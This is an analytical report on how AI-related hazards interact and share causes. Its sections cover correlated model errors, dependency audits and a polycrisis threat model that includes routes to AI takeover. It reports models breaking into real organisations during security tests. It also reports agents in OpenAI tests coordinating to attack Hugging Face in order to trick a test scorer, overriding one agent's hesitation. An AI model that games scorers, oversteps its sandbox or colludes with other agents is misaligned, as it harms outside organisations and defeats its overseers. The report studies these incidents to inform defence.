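The response to WannaCry dampened later hazards to some extent, as the National Health Service (NHS) received more money for security, including funds to replace old versions of Windows. The money did not prevent the 2024 attack on Synnovis, a company that runs laboratories for London hospitals. BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death* reports that one hospital trust named a long wait for a blood test among several factors in a death.

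### Cyber security to the economy

In late September and early October 2026, an attacker stole customer data from several South Korean lenders. The Korea Times' *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (2026) reports that seven firms and more than 67,000 people were affected. The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools* (2026) reports that at least nine banks were targeted, whether or not a leak was confirmed.

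There is good evidence that the attacker used AI. The security company CrowdStrike found that the attacker used ARTEX, an open-source tool in which an AI agent searches for weaknesses, together with several language models. The attacker also asked Claude where criminals sell Korean data. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) notes that the attacker's identity and the full extent of the theft are unconfirmed.

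AI's contribution is less clear. The attacker targeted peripheral systems, such as those for loan agents and contractors, and probably tried passwords from earlier leaks, which criminals did long before language models. AI may mainly have let the attacker work through many firms quickly. The banks were slow to notice in any case. Korea JoongAng Daily's *From banks to lenders, suspected AI hacks expose cracks* gives detection times of about 15 hours at Shinhan Bank, 42 at Hana Bank and 68 at KB Kookmin Bank.

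The AI-assisted data theft was observed, but its economic damage is still unknown. The country's financial regulator saw no sign of a leak that would directly allow unauthorised payments, but it warned of follow-on fraud. A caller who knows the details of someone's loan application can easily pass for the bank. To measure the damage, researchers would need to follow the exposed customers for a year and compare their fraud losses with those of similar customers whose records stayed safe. If the losses were the same, the theft would have caused alarm and clean-up costs but little else.

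The most recent attack with a cost estimate is WannaCry. Ghafur and colleagues valued the care that infected trusts failed to deliver at £5.9 million, with a range of £3.6 million to £8.2 million. The UK health department estimated a total of about £92 million. Most of that, £73 million, was for restoring data and systems. The other £19 million was lost output, assuming that the attack disrupted 1 per cent of all NHS care, including care from family doctors. Both estimates are small beside an annual health budget of more than £100 billion, so the link, though established at the grade "observed without AI", was weak in this instance.

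Much larger losses have only been forecast. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warning that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet and do "hundreds of billions of dollars in damage". Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security firm Expel, called the idea "far-fetched".

In response to the thefts, South Korea's financial supervisor sent the attacker's known internet addresses to about 500 firms. The Korea Times' *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (2026) reports that regulators are also considering looser rules on network separation, which keeps banks' internal systems apart from the internet. The change would let banks use AI in their defence. Looser rules could reduce the hazard, but intruders may also be able to use an opening made for a defensive tool.

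### Mental health to security

*Manipulating Minds* (2025), a report by Treyger, Matveyenko and Ayer for the US research organisation RAND, examines whether a hostile state could use chatbots to induce psychosis in people it wanted to harm or exploit. The mechanism is a loop in which a user voices an odd belief, the chatbot agrees, the user comes back with a stronger version, and the chatbot agrees again. A state that could tamper with a model, or influence how it treats particular users, might reinforce this loop. The report treats harm to selected people in sensitive posts as a more realistic worry than mass psychosis.

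The Danish search of psychiatric notes gives the first step some support, but it did not cover sabotage, leaks or political violence. To test the second step, a researcher would compare people with delusions who use chatbots heavily with people who have similar delusions but don't use chatbots heavily. If heavy use were not linked to security incidents, the incidents would be equally rare in both groups. They are so rare that the study would need an enormous sample.

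One criminal case comes close to showing this link. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a companion chatbot, which responded warmly when he told it that he was an assassin. The judge who sentenced him in 2023 accepted that he had been psychotic. However, he had tried to find work that would bring him near the royal family before he began talking to the chatbot. The chatbot may have encouraged him, but the case does not show that he would not have acted without it. The link is therefore "argued only", and there is even less evidence for the version with a hostile state behind it.

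Reports of harm have led developers to change their products. OpenAI said in October 2025 that an update had cut undesirable replies in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80 per cent. OpenAI measured the model's replies itself, and the effect on users is unknown.

### The economy to mental health and unrest

Job loss damages mental health. *Unemployment impairs mental health* (Paul and Moser, 2009) combined more than 300 studies and found psychological problems in 34 per cent of unemployed people and 16 per cent of people in work. Illness can also cost someone a job, so simply comparing the two groups exaggerates the effect. The studies that followed the same people over time found that distress rose after a job loss and fell when people found work again, which is evidence that losing a job does cause distress.

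In *Job Displacement and Mortality*, Sullivan and von Wachter (2009) compared men in Pennsylvania who lost steady jobs in mass layoffs with men of similar earnings who kept theirs. Studying mass layoffs makes it less likely that the men were let go because they were already sick. Among the men who lost their jobs, death rates were 50 to 100 per cent higher than expected in the year after the layoff, and still 10 to 15 per cent higher twenty years later.

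This may not apply well to AI, because the Pennsylvania workers lost long careers in declining industries, whereas the payroll evidence on AI mostly concerns young people whom firms did not hire. *Socioeconomic Decline and Death* (Schwandt and von Wachter, 2020) studied a closer parallel, Americans who entered the labour market in the recession of the early 1980s, and found that they had higher death rates by their late thirties. But a recession is temporary and reduces total output. AI might close off some careers permanently while making the country richer, which would leave more money to help those who lose out. That help could matter a good deal, since Paul and Moser found weaker effects in countries with better unemployment protection.

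The evidence on unrest is mixed. In *Do Working Men Rebel?* (2011), Berman and colleagues compared districts of Afghanistan, Iraq and the Philippines and found no sign that higher unemployment went with more insurgent attacks. If anything, districts with higher unemployment had fewer attacks, possibly because measures that suppress an insurgency, such as checkpoints, also put people out of work. In *Can Employment Reduce Lawlessness and Rebellion?* (2016), Blattman and Annan reported a randomised trial in Liberia that gave farm training and supplies to former fighters and other high-risk men. Those who received help did less illegal work and showed less interest in joining a war in a neighbouring country. The trial is better evidence of causation, but it is weak evidence that office automation would lead to riots in a rich country. The grade for both halves of this link is "observed without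 AI", with much more confidence in the half on mental health.

### Military affairs to cyber security and the economy

When states at war attack each other's computers, the damage can spread well beyond the targets. In June 2017, the NotPetya malware entered Ukrainian companies through an update to accounting software. Western governments blamed the Russian military, and the White House later put the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2023) compared customers of the firms it hit with similar companies whose suppliers had escaped. The customers' profits fell by about four times as much as those of the firms hit directly, and the drop was larger where customers had fewer alternative suppliers.

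Physical attacks can have the same result. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Amazon said that drones had struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. Businesses that rented computing there lost service, although nobody had targeted them in particular. If the war and cloud failures in the Gulf were unrelated, the failures would have been as common in the month before the war as during it.

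AI could strengthen the link in at least two ways. *Converging Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) argues that AI may shorten the time officials have to respond, which would make it easier for a limited clash to grow. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states might sabotage a rival's AI projects to keep it from gaining a decisive lead, which would make data centres military targets. Payne's simulated crises, in which language models often chose nuclear weapons, test one step of the first argument but involve no real commanders. The underlying link is classed as "observed without AI", and AI's contribution as "argued only".

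Ukraine offers an example of dampening. After years of Russian cyberattacks, it changed its law shortly before the 2022 invasion to let the government move data to servers abroad. Moving the data protected it from missiles but made the government dependent on foreign data centres.

### Cyber security to biology

The evidence for the two claims here is very different. The first is that attackers can disrupt the laboratories that societies rely on to detect and treat disease, which has already happened. After a cyber-attack on a laboratory company serving London, the two worst-affected trusts postponed 10,152 appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, according to NHS England's *Latest media statement on Synnovis cyber-attack*. Their staff could no longer match blood to patients, so they used type O, which is safe for nearly everyone, and this contributed to a national shortage. The same loss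 during an outbreak would slow diagnosis, though this is an inference. The grade for the first claim is "observed without AI".

The other claim is that intruders could steal dangerous biological knowledge, which someone could then use to cause harm. Hackers stole files on a COVID-19 vaccine from the European Medicines Agency in late 2020, but these concerned the vaccine's approval. No public case connects stolen data to a deliberate release of a pathogen. A thief would still need the skill to do the laboratory work, and the randomised trial of novices found no large advantage from 2025 models. *Converging Risks* draws on workshops with more than 300 participants to argue that AI risks in biology, cyber security and military affairs interact. This is informed opinion, and the link remains "argued only". Laboratories can weaken the link by keeping their most sensitive material off connected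 networks.

### The outages of November 2026

A cluster of failures can look like evidence that one failure caused the next. On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's email and messaging services failed for about a day. On 13 November, the US Federal Aviation Administration stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours, and airlines cancelled about 12,500 flights, according to Protos' *A bad week for critical infrastructure* (2026). Payments at JPMorgan Chase slowed on 16 November, and some of Apple's services went down on 17 November.

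Rob Karas of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had his team compare a week of network outages with the previous 52 weeks. On 18 November he said outages were up only "a little bit", MeriTalk reported. If by "last week" he meant the previous calendar week, his count left out the outages at Chase and Apple.

Other measures gave a more dramatic result. TechRadar's *Yes, it's been the worst week of major outages for 13 years* (2026) takes its title from an analysis by the researcher Rohit Krishnan. UA.News' *In the US, Downdetector recorded 6.4 million outage reports in a week* uses figures from Downdetector, a website where users report faults. That total is four times the usual number.

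These findings are compatible because a count of outages ignores their size. A four-hour halt to American aviation and a ten-minute fault at a small internet provider each add one. Suppose that 100 outages in a normal week each affect 10,000 people. If the next week has 103, and three of them affect 5 million people each, the count rises by 3 per cent and the number of people affected rises sixteenfold. Karas's comparison is good evidence against a general increase in failures, such as one would expect from a broad sabotage campaign, but it is not evidence that the week was ordinary for passengers or bank customers.

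Outage counts also fluctuate. *2020-2022 global network outage report and internet health check* (abednarz, 2024), which collects figures from the monitoring company ThousandEyes, shows US outages rising from 48 to 78 in a single week of 2022. A modest increase could go undetected amid that much variation.

The complaint totals are also flawed. About 3.9 million of the 6.4 million reports were about Microsoft. Without them the week would have had 2.5 million, against a usual 1.6 million, so one failure accounts for most of the excess. A stranded passenger may also never visit the website, so the ground stop barely shows in a measure dominated by email.

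Neither kind of figure shows whether the failures were connected. Suppose major outages are independent and happen once every two weeks on average. Four or more would fall in the same week about once in 11 years, which is close to the 13 years in Krishnan's analysis. If they happen once a month on average, such a week would come about once in 200 years. The estimate depends almost entirely on which outages count as major, and people usually choose the definition and the dates after noticing the cluster.

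CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) lists a separate cause for each failure, including a hidden software defect at Microsoft and a router replacement at the FAA. Microsoft's defect came with a network fix that the company had begun installing in the summer, according to WSOC-TV's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026). No published account describes one of these failures causing another.

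Senator Mark Warner suggested a different connection, that AI tools now find software flaws faster than companies can safely repair them, so companies rush out updates that break things. This would give the failures a common cause. To test the idea, an investigator would compare failure rates at organisations that had just installed urgent security updates with rates at similar organisations that had not. Downdetector's owner says the complaints it collects can neither confirm nor refute the idea. For now, Warner's explanation is "argued only", and coincidence remains a reasonable explanation for the week's failures.

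### The links and their grades

The table splits two of the six links, because their halves rest on different evidence.

| Direction | Mechanism | Evidence grade | What would change the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber security to health | Lost records and late results delay treatment | Observed without AI | A hospital attack with documented use of AI, and higher death rates than at comparable hospitals |
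| Cyber security to the economy | Lost output, repair costs and fraud with stolen data | Observed without AI; the AI-assisted theft in South Korea has no measured loss yet | Higher fraud losses among the exposed Korean customers than among similar customers |
| Mental health to security | A chatbot reinforces a delusion, and the user commits violence or betrays a secret | Argued only | An investigation showing that a chatbot changed what an attacker or insider did |
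| The economy to mental health | Loss of work, income and prospects | Observed without AI | Worse health among people who lost work to AI than among similar people who did not |
| The economy to unrest | People without work have less to lose by fighting | Observed without AI, with conflicting results | More unrest in places where AI has cut jobs than in similar places |
| Military affairs to cyber security and the economy | Wartime attacks spread through software and suppliers, or destroy data centres | Observed without AI | Records showing that AI advice or an AI-run operation widened a conflict |
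| Cyber security to biology, through disruption | Laboratories cannot test samples or match blood | Observed without AI | A laboratory attack with documented use of AI |
| Cyber security to biology, through theft | Stolen knowledge helps someone cause an outbreak | Argued only | A documented attempt that used stolen material |

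## Finding causes that several hazards share

Senator Warner attributed the outages of November 2026 to companies rushing out repairs, which would be a common cause. An analyst who asks only whether the first failure led to the second will miss such a cause.

Failures involving AI can share a cause in at least four ways. Many institutions may use the same model, so that one defect affects a bank's loan decisions and a hospital's triage in the same week. They may depend on the same supplier. In October 2025 a fault at Amazon's data centres in Virginia disrupted services as different as Snapchat, Signal and several British banks. They may run the same faulty software, as airlines and hospitals did in July 2024, when an update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Rival companies may face the same commercial pressure to release products early, and skip the same checks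 as a result.

### The beta-factor method

Nuclear engineers have worked on this problem for decades. A reactor has backup pumps in case one fails, but the backups help little if a single flood or maintenance error stops them all. In the 1970s the American engineer Karl Fleming proposed a simple way to account for this, the beta-factor method. It divides each system's failures into those that affect only that system and those from a cause that disables every system in the group. Beta (β) is the fraction of failures that come from a shared cause.

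Suppose three hospitals each have a records system that fails in a given year with probability 0.01 (an invented figure). If the failures are independent, the probability that all three systems fail in the same year is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

Now suppose that 10 per cent of each system's failures come from a shared cause, so β is 0.1. The shared cause occurs with probability 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001, and disables all three systems. Each system also has a probability of 0.009 of failing from a separate cause, and the chance that all three do so at once is below one in a million. The total probability that all three fail is about one in a thousand, roughly a thousand times the figure for independent failures.

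The calculation assumes that the three systems are equally reliable, that the shared cause always disables all of them, and that their other failures are independent. It also requires a value for β, which nuclear engineers estimate from long records of failed pumps and valves. No equivalent records exist for AI. The answer would be about one in 10,000 with a β of 1 per cent and three in 1,000 with 30 per cent, so an analyst should report the result for several values. Adding a fourth system exposed to the same cause would barely change the answer, whereas halving β would halve it.

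Commercial pressure does not fit this method well, because it makes failures more likely without causing them all at once. Suppose one year in five is rushed for everybody, and three developers each miss a serious fault with probability 0.04 in a rushed year and 0.0025 in a calm one. Each developer's average is still 0.01, but the probability that all three miss a fault in the same year is about 13 in a million. That is well above the one in a million expected if their failures were independent, but far below one in a thousand. In this example, a shared deadline raises the risk of joint failure much less than a shared component does.

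### Whether different models make the same mistakes

An institution could try to reduce β by using models from different companies, or by having one model check another. Either approach works best if the models make different mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this with two large collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. Since two good models will often agree on right answers, they looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two had picked the same option.

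| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after the researchers allowed for shared companies and designs. A Google model and a Writer model gave the same wrong answer more than 99 per cent of the time, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

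However, two models may agree more often than random guessing would predict because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people also tend to fall for the same ones. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares each pair's agreement on a question with how often other models choose the same wrong answer to that question. The test can also be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 of its models failed, and traced some of the models' agreement to flawed questions.

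More recent work suggests that the problem persists among the best models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), models judged which of two answers was better. Among leading models from different companies, the average correlation between errors was 0.42, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. The correlation among judges from Google's Gemini family was almost the same, 0.40, so using judges from different companies did not make their errors less correlated. Between a leading model and an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), the correlation was only 0.07. The experiment does not identify the reason.

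These correlations allow a rough estimate of what a checker would miss. Suppose a model makes the wrong choice in 100 of 1,000 cases, and a second model with the same error rate checks it.

- If their errors are independent, both are wrong in about 10 cases, and those mistakes get through.
- If the correlation is 0.42, both are wrong in about 48.
- If the checker is a weaker model that errs in 250 cases, but the correlation is only 0.07, both are wrong in about 34.

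The weaker checker lets fewer mistakes through, but it also flags about 216 correct choices, compared with 52 for the stronger one, and reviewers have to look at each of them. Which checker is better depends on how much harm a missed mistake does and how much time the reviewers have.

Adding more models helps less than expected. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that all 67 models it tested failed the same 17 of 330 problems, about 5 per cent. The correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3 per cent, so an analyst who relied on them would have underestimated how often every model fails on the same problem. With only 17 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent. On one multiple-choice test the rate was close to zero, perhaps because at least one of 67 models is likely to guess right.

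Confidence is not a reliable warning sign either. In a small exploratory comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic models, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found 6 of 46 questions that all four models answered wrongly, and the two companies' models were often confident in the mistakes they shared. A second model is still useful as a check, but its agreement is much weaker evidence than an independent expert's. An institution should test both models on its own cases, using answers that people have verified, and measure how often they fail together.

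### One contractor, four developers

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations during security tests. Four of these developers had hired the same contractor, Irregular, which tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks, so the incidents were less independent than the headlines suggested.

The fullest first-hand account is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had reached real systems, affecting three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but Irregular's test machines were connected to the internet, and neither company had noticed.

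In one scenario, the contractor had also given its fictional target a name that matched a real website. When Claude could not reach the simulated company, it found the real one, broke in and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another scenario, Claude published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had detected the intrusions.

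OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the same contractor had left internet access open during tests of its models, and that a model had exploited a real website with the same name as the fictional target. The public evidence for the other two developers is second-hand. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) names Meta, and ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google confirmed intrusions by Gemini in May. An Irregular spokesperson attributed Google's case to the same problem.

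Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the disclosures to a single test scenario, while Anthropic describes three. The coincidence of names can explain only one of Anthropic's three incidents, but the open internet connection was present in all of them, so it is more likely to be the common cause.

Treating the four developers' risks as independent would have greatly underestimated the chance that all four would fail. If each had a one in 100 chance of such a failure in a year, the chance of all four failing that year would be one in 100 million. But all four used the same contractor, so a single mistake was enough to cause all four failures. The timing of the announcements hid this shared cause. According to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026), Irregular told the developers in late July, but they disclosed the intrusions separately.

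A similar incident at AISI does not belong in this group, because AISI had deliberately given models internet access to make its tests realistic. Some models then acted outside the simulated network, and OpenAI says that 2 of the 19 events involved one of its models. An analyst could still list "internet access during tests" as a shared condition, but fixing Irregular's machines would not have prevented AISI's incident.

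Commercial pressure may have contributed. Irregular says it usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete its tests, and Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reports that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blames human error and time pressure. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has also sued OpenAI, alleging a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. Lahav's explanation is plausible, but nobody has published a comparison of mistakes in rushed and unhurried tests. The evidence that pressure was a common cause across developers is "argued only".

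### The attack on Hugging Face

The July attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, began in OpenAI's internal security tests, and Irregular was not involved.

OpenAI was running agents in separate sandboxes, virtual computers meant to keep each agent isolated. But all the sandboxes relied on one internal service for installing software, so the isolation of every sandbox depended on that service. Agents used it to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

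METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, examined about 1,300 transcripts from 7 to 13 July. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack. The reason they gave most often in their recorded reasoning was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. OpenAI says many agents feared that the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

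Besides sharing a software service, the agents were largely copies with the same tendencies, because most of the activity came from a single internal model. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 per cent. Many agents were also working on the same kind of task, a problem that OpenAI's models had never solved. The test had 198 such problems out of 898, and they made up 93 per cent of the problems discussed on the message board.

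The agents also influenced one another, so common cause is only part of the explanation. One agent noted that it should not do unauthorised harm to a real company and paused. Another then posted a go-ahead signal with a six-minute deadline. The shared service and shared model made the agents likely to fail in the same way, and the messages amplified the failure. The beta-factor method covers the shared causes but leaves out the amplification, which a test of one agent alone would also have missed.

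The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. One OpenAI team had seen message-board activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp its importance. Staff erased the board when they rebuilt the service, and agents had a new one by 8 July. OpenAI later paused some training. METR and Redwood did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or the full extent of the intrusion, so the account of the damage comes mainly from OpenAI.

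### Auditing dependencies

In a dependency audit, an auditor looks for shared causes before they produce a failure. The auditor lists everything each essential service needs, then traces each item to its supplier and to that supplier's suppliers. The auditor then removes one item on paper, records everything that would stop, and restores the item before removing the next.

The table shows an invented audit for a hospital and its local ambulance service. The item removed is a cloud provider called North.

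| Service | Direct supplier | What it relies on | Without North | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient records | Firm A | North | Stops | Paper charts, for about three days |
| Laboratory | The hospital itself | A login service on North | Stops, because staff cannot log in | None |
| Ambulance dispatch | Firm B | A second cloud provider, and maps on North | Slows | Radio and printed maps |
| AI that drafts prescriptions | Firm C | Model M on the second cloud | Continues | Doctors write them |
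| AI that checks prescriptions | Firm D | Model M on the second cloud | Continues | Pharmacists check them |

The laboratory runs on the hospital's own servers, so a list of direct suppliers would have missed its dependence on North. The last two rows show that the drafting and checking tools both use model M, although the hospital bought them from different firms.

Removing model M on paper would show that both tools stop, which staff would notice at once, but not what happens if the model keeps working and recommends the wrong dose. The auditor therefore needs to do a second exercise for each model, assuming that it gives the same wrong answer everywhere and working out who would notice. Here the checking tool might well approve the wrong dose, so catching it would depend on the pharmacists.

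AI developers should include their testing contractors in the list. *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary in SC Media, argues that a customer should be able to find out months later whether its tests used a faulty configuration. That requires the contractor to record the configuration of every run. In August, Irregular would not say publicly whether the fault had affected other clients (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*).

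An audit may be incomplete because suppliers may refuse to name their own suppliers, and its list goes out of date whenever a supplier changes provider. The auditor also has to imagine what each shared component could be used for. OpenAI's engineers knew that the sandboxes shared a service for installing software, but they would not necessarily have realized from a list that agents could use it to communicate.

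### When diversification is worth the cost

Replacing a shared supplier with several independent ones makes simultaneous failures less likely, but it does not necessarily reduce the total number of failures. Suppose three neighbouring hospitals use one records supplier, which fails in one year out of 100 and takes all three offline. If they switch to three independent suppliers that are equally reliable, at least one hospital will go offline in about three years out of 100, but all three will almost never go offline together. In both cases, the average is three hospital failures per 100 years.

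Diversification therefore helps most when simultaneous failures do more harm than the same number of separate ones. Simultaneous failures of patient record systems do much more harm, because a hospital that loses its computers needs neighbouring hospitals that can take its patients. For payroll, three late payments in one week do about as much harm as three in different years, so a single good supplier is probably better.

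Using three suppliers can have large drawbacks. The hospitals must manage three contracts and repair three sets of security flaws, and nurses who move between hospitals must learn three systems. A smaller supplier may also be less secure. If each new system fails in two years out of 100, the hospitals suffer twice as many failures on average, though they are better protected against losing all their systems at once. That protection may be weaker than it looks if the new suppliers rent from the same cloud provider or use models that make the same mistakes.

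Some cheaper measures reduce β without a new supplier. The hospitals could install each routine update at one site a day before the others, so that a faulty update disables only one. Delaying an urgent security repair leaves the other two open to attack, so managers have to decide which danger is greater. Offline copies of records and practice with paper charts protect against both faulty updates and attacks, because they don't depend on the network.

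## Judging whether combined harms could become a catastrophe

A hospital will usually recover from losing its computers if it has offline records and nurses who can work from paper charts. Some philosophers argue that AI could cause so many harms at once, each making the others worse, that a whole society would lose the means to recover. Researchers have so far observed mostly local and temporary links between hazards, so this conclusion is a large extrapolation from the evidence.

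### Bales's three claims

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, divides the argument into three claims:

- **Harms.** AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm. His examples are cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, dangerous weapons, accidents, unemployment or lower wages, and concentrated wealth and power.
- **Interaction.** Together, these harms will be much worse than the sum of what each would do alone.
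- **Catastrophe.** The total will cause or constitute an existential catastrophe. Besides extinction, Bales counts the unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and a permanent, dystopian dictatorship.

He aims only to show that this could happen and deserves more study, and he acknowledges that he has not shown it to be likely. He compares his approach to the way NASA considers how a space mission could go wrong. Its engineers look for failures plausible enough to guard against, without claiming that any of them will occur.

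Bales also assumes that power stays divided among many governments and companies, that change is slow enough for people to keep up with the help of AI tools, and that no AI agent pursues its goals without limit. In this future, AI becomes much more capable and spreads through the economy, the armed forces and research. He doesn't defend these assumptions, but they make his argument relevant to people who doubt that a superintelligent machine will suddenly take over the world.

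One of Bales's assumptions, that agents would not adopt wildly unexpected strategies for innocuous goals, already looks doubtful. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, apparently to find out how a test was scored. This is much less extreme than the hypothetical AI that conquers the world to make paperclips, which Bales mainly wanted to exclude. But if the assumption is wrong, the world is more dangerous than the one he describes.

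The catastrophe claim can be true even when one harm would have been enough to cause the catastrophe. It would hold, for example, if an engineered pandemic would have destroyed civilisation in any case, and unemployment and disinformation merely made it worse. Bales acknowledges this and concentrates on cases in which several harms matter. Anyone who uses his argument as a reason to study interactions should also require that the catastrophe would have been much less likely or much less severe without those interactions.

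### Four ways to lose the ability to respond

Bales argues that some harms reduce society's capacity to respond and so make every other harm worse. The nurses who cannot carry paper charts because an outbreak has filled the wards are a small example. He uses this general mechanism to argue that hazards interact, rather than arguing for each pair separately, and describes four ways it could work.

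If AI increases inequality, it could weaken the social contract. More people would compete for a limited number of elite positions, and those who fail may try to overthrow the elite with support from a population that feels left behind, an account Bales takes from the historical work of Turchin and of Acemoglu and Johnson. The resulting conflict would weaken the state. However, studies disagree about how unemployment relates to unrest, and inequality usually builds up over years, which gives governments time to respond with taxes, insurance and retraining.

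**Exhausted institutions.** Responding to one harm uses staff and money that will be needed to respond to another. At its peaks, Covid left the UK health service with little spare capacity. This mechanism has therefore been observed without AI, and it is the best supported of the four. Repeated disasters can also leave people too tired or defeatist to use the resources they still have.

AI could exhaust an institution even if no disaster occurs. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes an agency that receives a million coherent, rule-abiding submissions. If an official needed five minutes for each, reading them all would take about 50 people a full year. The agency could use AI to sort them, which would help a good deal if most were near-duplicates but much less if each made a slightly different point. Something similar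 happened in 2017, when the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on internet rules. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. The fake comments corrupted the consultation, but the commission still made its decision that year.

**Insulated elites.** Rich people can pay for private hospitals and gated communities, so they may notice AI's harms less and have less reason to use their power to reduce those harms. This argument is plausible for unemployment and street violence but weaker for cyberattacks and epidemics, because a private hospital may rent its records system from the same cloud provider as a public one, and its patients can catch the same diseases.

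**Degraded public knowledge.** Disinformation could lead people to believe false things or distrust reliable sources, leaving them unable to agree on what the problem is. Bales himself notes that disinformation campaigns have probably had little effect on elections so far. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite AI-generated calls imitating President Biden, which reached an estimated 25,000 New Hampshire voters in January 2024. In a small example of dampening, the Federal Communications Commission ruled within weeks that the law on robocalls covers AI-generated voices.

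These mechanisms could also strengthen one another. In Bales's example, disinformation damages the economy, the resulting unemployment alienates people, and alienated people believe more disinformation. Such a loop is most dangerous when each round is nearly as strong as the last, but nobody has measured how strong this one is.

### Three routes to a permanent loss

A society can respond badly to its problems without suffering an existential catastrophe. Bales proposes three ways that a bad response could lead to one. At this stage he drops his starting assumptions, because a polycrisis might itself change the world they describe.

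In the first route, a few people, companies or states gain extreme power. They have the best AI and keep control with surveillance and automated armies, while weakened institutions fail to stop them. If their rule became permanent, humanity could lose most of what it might have achieved, even if nobody died.

Another route is systemic loss of control. Organisations hand more decisions to AI because it is cheaper or faster, and those that refuse lose out to competitors. Eventually AI systems make most of the important decisions. Many of them serve narrow interests, or pursue a measure that only roughly matches what people want. For example, a system told to raise economic output might choose a highly polluting industrial policy. People may then struggle to regain control of these decisions because they have lost the skills, cannot agree on the cause, or fear that rivals will not do the same.

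The last route is a takeover by AI systems. Bales doesn't make the full case that a takeover could happen, but he argues that a polycrisis would make one easier, because people might already have delegated a lot of power to AI, and those who should resist would be less able to notice the danger and coordinate. A system might then need less ability to take over than it would today.

In the first two routes, most people could remain alive, and perhaps prosperous, in a world they no longer govern. Evidence about courts, elections and whether an organisation can still stop using an AI system it dislikes therefore matters more for these routes than evidence about how quickly engineers can restore electricity.

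### Why the argument gives no probability

Bales deliberately leaves out the benefits of AI. He sets aside the possibility that AI helps defenders against cyberattacks more than it helps attackers, as well as AI that detects phishing or strengthens governments. He also leaves out dampening, such as when a dramatic accident leads to careful regulation.

His reason is that harms will outweigh benefits in the scenarios where things go most wrong. That is true almost by definition, but it doesn't show how common those scenarios are. An engineer could list every way a bridge might collapse without considering its inspections or repairs. The list would be useful, but nobody could use it to calculate the chance that the bridge will fall.

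A claim can therefore be "plausible" without being probable. Suppose, using invented figures, that the harms claim is certain, the interaction claim has a 30 per cent chance of being true, and the catastrophe claim has a 5 per cent chance if the other two are true. The chance that all three are true is then 1.5 per cent. If the catastrophe claim's chance is instead one in 10,000, the combined chance falls to 0.003 per cent. Bales gives no figures of his own.

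The evidence for his harms claim has become stronger since he finished the paper in February 2025, when he called the cyber skills of language models rudimentary. Results on AISI's Zero Energy range have made that description outdated. But better evidence that AI can cause one kind of harm does little to support the other two claims, and most of the doubt is about those.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

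Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, reaches a similar worry by a different method. She calls the familiar scenario, in which a superintelligent AI abruptly destroys or disempowers humanity, *decisive* risk. In *accumulative* risk, a series of smaller disruptions gradually weakens society until a further shock, possibly a modest one, causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Climate change builds up in a similar way, through greenhouse gas emissions that each matter little but have a large combined effect.

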